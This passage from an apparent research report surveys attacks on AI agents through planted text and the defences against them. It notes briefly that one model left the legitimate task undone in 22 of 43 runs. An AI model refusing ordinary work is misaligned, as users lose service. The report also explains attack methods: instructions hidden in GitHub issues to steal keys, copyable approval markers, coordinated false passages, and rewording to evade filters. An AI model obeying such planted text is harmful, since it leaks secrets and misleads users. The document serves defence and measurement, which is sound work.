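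As with web pages, exposure can be high even when attacks are rare, because attackers choose where to write. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular kind of agent run by the project itself, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine named the agent's own tools or output fields, so their writers had evidently studied the project's setup. Nineteen were in repositories owned by six large technology companies. The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to steal passwords or access keys.

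On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some of them months after posting. Eight had disappeared. The attacker had removed seven of those posts along with the repositories, and only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so a later agent can still read it.

The count is a lower bound because it leaves out visible instructions and the data include only a small share of recent comments. It also doesn't show whether any of the attacks worked on the live agents. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five current models. They gave each model simulated tools and had it act as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted.

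Four of the five models never carried out an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out eight in whole or in part (19%), and seven of those targeted agents that sort issues. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models such as Luna are a natural choice for work that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the more resistant models, returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. Each model was tested only once on each attack, and real projects may add defences or use older models.

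Some projects' agents coordinate through hidden markers that anyone who can comment could copy, which may give attackers another way to manipulate the agents. Of the markers found, 47 record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a real marker, but they did not test whether the agents check who wrote a marker.

### Measured rates for browser agents

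Recent models resist planted instructions much better than those in the 2025 demonstrations. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its safety tests, lists no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. In late 2025, Anthropic had reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in browser use, or 1.4% with added safeguards. The trend is encouraging, but the tests may not be equally hard, and Anthropic ran them on its own models.

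In an independent test, Saban (2026, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*) also found no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With that many trials, the true success rate for those attacks could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban wrote the attacks by hand and suggests that the 42–98% success rates in earlier papers came largely from text that software had optimised against the model. A browser agent that resists handwritten attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to optimised ones.

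Broader tests, which also cover agents that write code or use other tools, find higher rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people, who could see the agents' full conversations, made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of 19 models.

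| Test | Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 system card | Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Browser, 140 attacks | 0% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | General, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | General, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan | Muse Spark | General, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | General, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
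| Public competition | 13 models | Tools, coding and computer use | 0.5–8.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models | Agents with various tools | 19.6% |

OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 20.0% rate may not apply to the company's current flagship.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed on platforms where they can post again after a failure. If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The measured rate is a little lower, at 2.0%, probably because some scenarios resist every attempt. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

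A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In Saban's study, the two models that resisted every browser attack followed up to 100% of attacks placed in add-on skills for coding agents. Anyone deploying an agent therefore needs an attack success rate measured on the channel it will read, with the tools it will have. Even a well-matched benchmark can mislead, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) warns that its artificial attacks may differ from those on real websites.

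These tests also plant instructions, so they don't measure how often an agent would act on false claims. In the experiments with fixed search results, false claims were far more effective than instructions. A shopping agent that ignores every planted instruction might still buy from a fraudulent shop because several reviews recommend it.

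## Defences from the publishing platform to the final answer

Part of the defence against false claims has to come from outside the model. It can begin on the site where the text appears.

### Moderation

Moderators can remove a planted post before any AI system reads it, which also protects human readers. Moderators also have evidence that a retrieval pipeline normally lacks, such as the age of an account and its other posts.

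Moderators struggle to remove only planted posts because most posts are genuine. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 new posts are planted, and moderators catch 90% of those but wrongly remove 2% of the rest. They would delete 9 planted posts and about 200 genuine ones, so more than nine in ten removals would be mistakes. The health forum that banned new posts on two subjects avoided judging posts one by one, but its members could no longer start a thread on either subject.

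A forum can also hold a new member's posts until a moderator approves them, though this slows conversation and makes more work for volunteers. Another option is a noindex tag, which asks search engines to leave a page out of their results. The tag covers a whole page, so it can hold back a new thread but not a comment added to an old thread, which is the case the Cornell Tech simulation tested. Wikis usually keep a public history of changes, so an editor can see who added a claim and undo the edit, as long as somebody is watching the page.

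### Google's spam rules

An earlier version of Google's spam policy covered content meant to deceive users or manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". The current version also lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification that existing rules apply to AI answers.

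Google's spam rules apply to several of the reported campaigns. They cover spam in forum threads, blog comments and uploaded files, as well as pages that give fake contact details for a company's customer support. They also cover text hidden from visitors to manipulate search engines, and abandoned domains bought mainly to exploit their ranking. PPC Land also lists "inauthentic mentions" of products, but Google's spam page has no such category.

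Google looks for policy violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy gives no detection rate, and enforcement can lag far behind a new rule. According to PPC Land, Google introduced its policy on site reputation abuse in March 2024, began enforcing it manually two months later, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025.

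That policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly to exploit the site's own ranking. Google generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so being on a respected forum probably helps a planted post rank at first. But the policy lists forums and comment sections as examples that do not break it. Google can still treat planted posts as user-generated spam if it detects them.

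The clarification also covers only Google's own answers. Removing a page from Google's index does not protect an assistant that finds pages another way, and most of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved in Chen and Koudas's study were missing from Google's top results. Google's spam filters may partly explain why Gemini showed fewer risky sites than Perplexity in Podqi's shopping test, but the test did not separate the effect of the filters from other differences between the services.

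### Source lists and weights

An AI system can also exclude some search results. In the Cornell Tech study, blocking eight large platforms barely changed the measured quality of reports, but an attacker could move to a site that isn't blocked. A list of approved sites is harder to get around. An assistant that takes bank telephone numbers only from the banks' own domains would ignore a false number on a forum, however often it appeared. The same restriction would work poorly for restaurant recommendations, because much of the useful information comes from customers.

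A gentler method is to give some sources more weight, which language models already do to some extent. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the facts to invented sources. Government agencies carried the most weight, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. In 11 of the models, both kinds of institution carried more weight than both kinds of individual.

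Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this order, leading models to prefer it to the more credible source's claim. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

Models also favoured social media accounts with more followers, and followers can be bought. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly which source was more credible chose the opposite of the one it favoured when resolving a conflict. An operator should therefore test which sources a system favours in its answers, rather than rely on what it says about their credibility. Source labels should be set from the page's domain, since a page can name a false author.

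### Why agreement can mislead

Many defences check whether sources agree. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question from each document separately. Another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages.

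In one test with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers put a hostile instruction in one of ten documents. The defence raised accuracy from 31.2% to 59.6% when the hostile document came first, and from 41.0% to 65.4% when it came last. On clean documents, the defence lowered accuracy only slightly, from 66.6% to 66.0%.

Shen and colleagues also prove that the method excludes every poisoned document with high probability if the set is large, at most a fifth of it is poisoned, and the contradiction checker rarely errs. They argue that search engines make top positions hard to poison. However, about half of the first-ranked pages for Luo and Chen's product queries were user-generated, which gives reason to doubt this.

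Agreement among sources is strong evidence only when they are independent. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an honest report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, from 1:9 to 3:1, which raises the probability to 75%. If one person wrote all three reports, they count as one, so the odds rise only to 1:3 and the probability to 25%. If that person is an attacker who would have written them whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 10%.

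Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured what happens when one party supplies several texts. For each question, they wrote three differently worded passages supporting the same false claim and added them to a pool from which the retriever chose five. At least one of the three reached the model in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, giving the attacker a majority of the five. The rates may be lower on the open web, because these passages skipped the first search stage.

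When planted text reached the model, the false answer appeared 57.6% of the time without a defence. With ReliabilityRAG or the older RobustRAG, it still appeared 51.2% of the time, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 32.8% to 21.6%. The defences worked much better against a single planted passage, which succeeded in 22.8% of cases, than against three, which succeeded in 59.1%.

Li and colleagues propose CoordGuard, a filter that looks for coordination by searching for a group of passages that closely resemble both one another and the question. Removing every such group cut attack success to 16.7%, but also cut clean accuracy to 19.2%, because genuine pages about the same fact resemble one another too. When a version of the filter intervened only in unusual cases, accuracy stayed at 31.5% and 33.1% of attacks succeeded.

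An AI system can also create false agreement without an attacker. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes how different agents can summarise, translate and critique one source, so that it then appears to be three. A deep-research agent should therefore trace each claim back to its original page before counting how many sources support it. Even then, separate pages may share an owner. Registration records, publication dates and repeated phone numbers can reveal a link, but finding no link doesn't prove that the pages are independent. For a support number, checking the company's own site is more reliable than finding ten forum posts that agree.

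### TRIS and filters for stored collections

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters that sit between the retriever and the model:

- **Clustering:** a second embedding model groups the retrieved texts by similarity, and the system keeps the largest group.
- **Overlap:** the system drops texts whose opening words closely copy the question, as planted texts often do to get retrieved.
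- **Consistency:** a language model answers the question from memory, then checks each text. The system drops a text that strongly contradicts the answer, unless it seems to be a legitimate update.

The researchers tested TRIS on 100 questions from each of three public collections, with five planted texts per question. The system retrieved 50 texts and used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer. With the first two filters, attack success fell from 67% to 3% on the first collection, from 87% to 14% on the second and from 64% to 4% on the third. Accuracy recovered to 74%, 58% and 76% respectively, compared with 74–82% when nothing was planted.

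Results for the first collection show how much each filter contributed. "Simple" texts start with the question, while researchers optimised the others against the retriever.

| Filters | Success, simple texts | Success, optimised texts | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | – |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 0.01 s |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 s |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% | 0.01 s |
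| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

The overlap filter accounts for most of the headline result, but attackers can evade it by rewording their texts. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the planted texts, the filter caught almost none of them, and attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the first two filters. Adding the consistency check reduced that to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took another 16–19 seconds per question. That delay may be acceptable for a medical query but not for routine search.

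The consistency check also depends on the model's training having covered the subject. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it gave no verdict and let every text through. The other filters removed all the planted texts in that test, but reworded texts about a recent event could still get through. The lack of earlier information to check against also makes data voids attractive to attackers.

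TRIS also failed when the system retrieved only five texts, with attacks succeeding 85–93% of the time. The researchers attribute this to unreliable clustering with so few texts. Five planted texts could also fill all five places, leaving no genuine texts. When the system retrieved 50 texts, attack success stayed at 4% with up to 20 planted texts, but 20 is still a minority of 50, and that test used only 25 questions.

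### A filter with a provable guarantee

Unlike TRIS, RobustRAG offers a guarantee, within limits, against attacks that its designers didn't try. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each passage separately, so a poisoned passage can't affect how it reads the others. In one version, the software then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

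The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the method reduces to a vote. Let k be the number of retrieved passages and k′ the number that an attacker controls. Among the k − k′ genuine passages, let a be the votes for the correct answer and b the votes for its closest rival. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the rival, so the correct answer is certain to win if

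a > b + k′.

If an attacker controls one of ten passages, nine are genuine. If five of those support the correct answer, three support a rival and one is irrelevant, the correct answer wins even if the poisoned passage supports the rival, because 5 > 3 + 1. If the split is four to three, the attacker can force a tie, and the guarantee fails. If the attacker controls five passages, the guarantee fails even when all five genuine passages support the correct answer, because 5 is not greater than 0 + 5.

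In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues assumed one poisoned passage in ten. Their method guaranteed a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short written answers, whatever the poisoned passage contained. Two published kinds of attack succeeded at most 15% of the time against the method, compared with up to 97% against undefended question answering. The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

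The certificate applies to test questions with known answers, so a live system can't attach one to each reply. It also covers only a set number of poisoned passages, so a guarantee against one protects against a dishonest publisher only if that publisher can't place a second page in the results. In a data void, there may be no genuine passages to outvote the poisoned ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that when malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person relying only on the retrieved passages could not answer correctly.

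### Instructions, permissions and Google Workspace

A developer can also defend against instructions hidden in retrieved text by marking outside text as data and training the model to ignore any commands in it. Training does not guarantee this, however, and the model sometimes follows the commands anyway.

Limits on what an agent may do still work when the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the GitHub demonstrations, agents read private files and then posted their contents publicly. A rule against public posting after reading private data would have blocked those leaks however the hostile text was worded. It would also block an owner who wanted to publish a summary of private notes, unless the owner could approve an exception.

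Google combines both approaches in Workspace, its suite of email and office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes several layers:

- **Fixed rules** require user confirmation, clean up web addresses, and restrict how an agent may combine tools. Engineers can change these settings quickly when a new attack appears.
- **Detectors** include trained classifiers and language models that receive instructions for spotting attacks.
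- **Model training** teaches Gemini to ignore commands in the data it reads.

Google's staff, automated tools and outside researchers look for new attacks. The company generates variants of each one, uses some for training and keeps others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defence. The TRIS results show why that comparison is worthwhile, since adding the third filter raised the success rate of simple attacks from 3% to 9%.

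Gavish reports that training has reduced attack success without slowing normal work, but gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each layer contributes. User confirmation also depends on people reading what they approve, and Invariant Labs found that many users switch to automatic approval. None of the permission rules would stop a plain answer from containing a false support number, because answering requires no special permission.

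### Warnings, links and abstention

If false text gets through every earlier step, the answer can still include a warning that its support is weak. According to India TV's summary of a BBC report, researchers have noticed chatbots adding warnings, flagging low confidence and skipping questionable sites. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning.

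Links are more common but offer limited protection. Nearly every successful attempt in that experiment included a link to the planted page, but a reader would have had to open the page and notice that nothing else supported the claim. An interface could help by stating that a claim has only one page supporting it, or that anyone can edit the page.

A system can also decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with an option to say that the question couldn't be answered, which was reasonable because two equally plausible facts conflicted. Most models seldom chose this option. Its average probability was 0.2% for the smallest OLMo-2 model and 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models more likely to decline. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. Current commercial models may behave differently.

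How much evidence a system should require depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth b, a wrong one costs h, and declining is worth zero, the system should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds

h / (b + h).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, as might be true for a question about a restaurant, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm, as might be true for a bank's phone number, the threshold is 95%. This likelihood is hard to estimate when an attacker is trying to inflate the estimate.

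*PRA-RAG* (2026) presents a newer filter with a certified limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the result. It sets a minimum accuracy and seeks the lowest attack success rate that can be reached while maintaining it, because a system that refused every question would prevent every attack but be useless. Operators can judge a policy of abstaining the same way.

### What operators can monitor

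Unlike outside auditors, operators can record every page their system retrieves, including pages it never cites. They should store the text as the system received it, since a site can show a crawler something different from what a person sees later.

With those records, an operator can calculate how often each page recurs within a topic and list the recurring pages that outsiders can edit. The list may be short enough to review. In the Cornell Tech study, STORM had 163 such pages across 11 topics. For each page, software can compare the latest text with the previous copy and show a reviewer any new product name, phone number or web address.

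The interval between checks determines how many users an edit can reach. If users ask Q questions a day, a page appears for a share r of them, and the operator checks it every d days, an edit made at a random time reaches an average of

Q × r × d / 2

questions before the next check. For a page that appears in 10% of 1,000 daily questions, that is 350 questions with weekly checks and 50 with daily ones. The operator can therefore check the most frequently retrieved pages every day and the rest less often.

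Operators can also rerun a fixed set of questions to see whether the mix of sources has changed. An agent's records should include its actions as well as the pages it read, so a reviewer can connect an unexpected email or payment to the text that preceded it.

A watch list of recurring pages will miss a new page about a subject that nobody has asked about before. To catch such pages, an operator can flag answers that depend on a single recently published page and have a person review the riskiest, such as those with payment details or medical advice.
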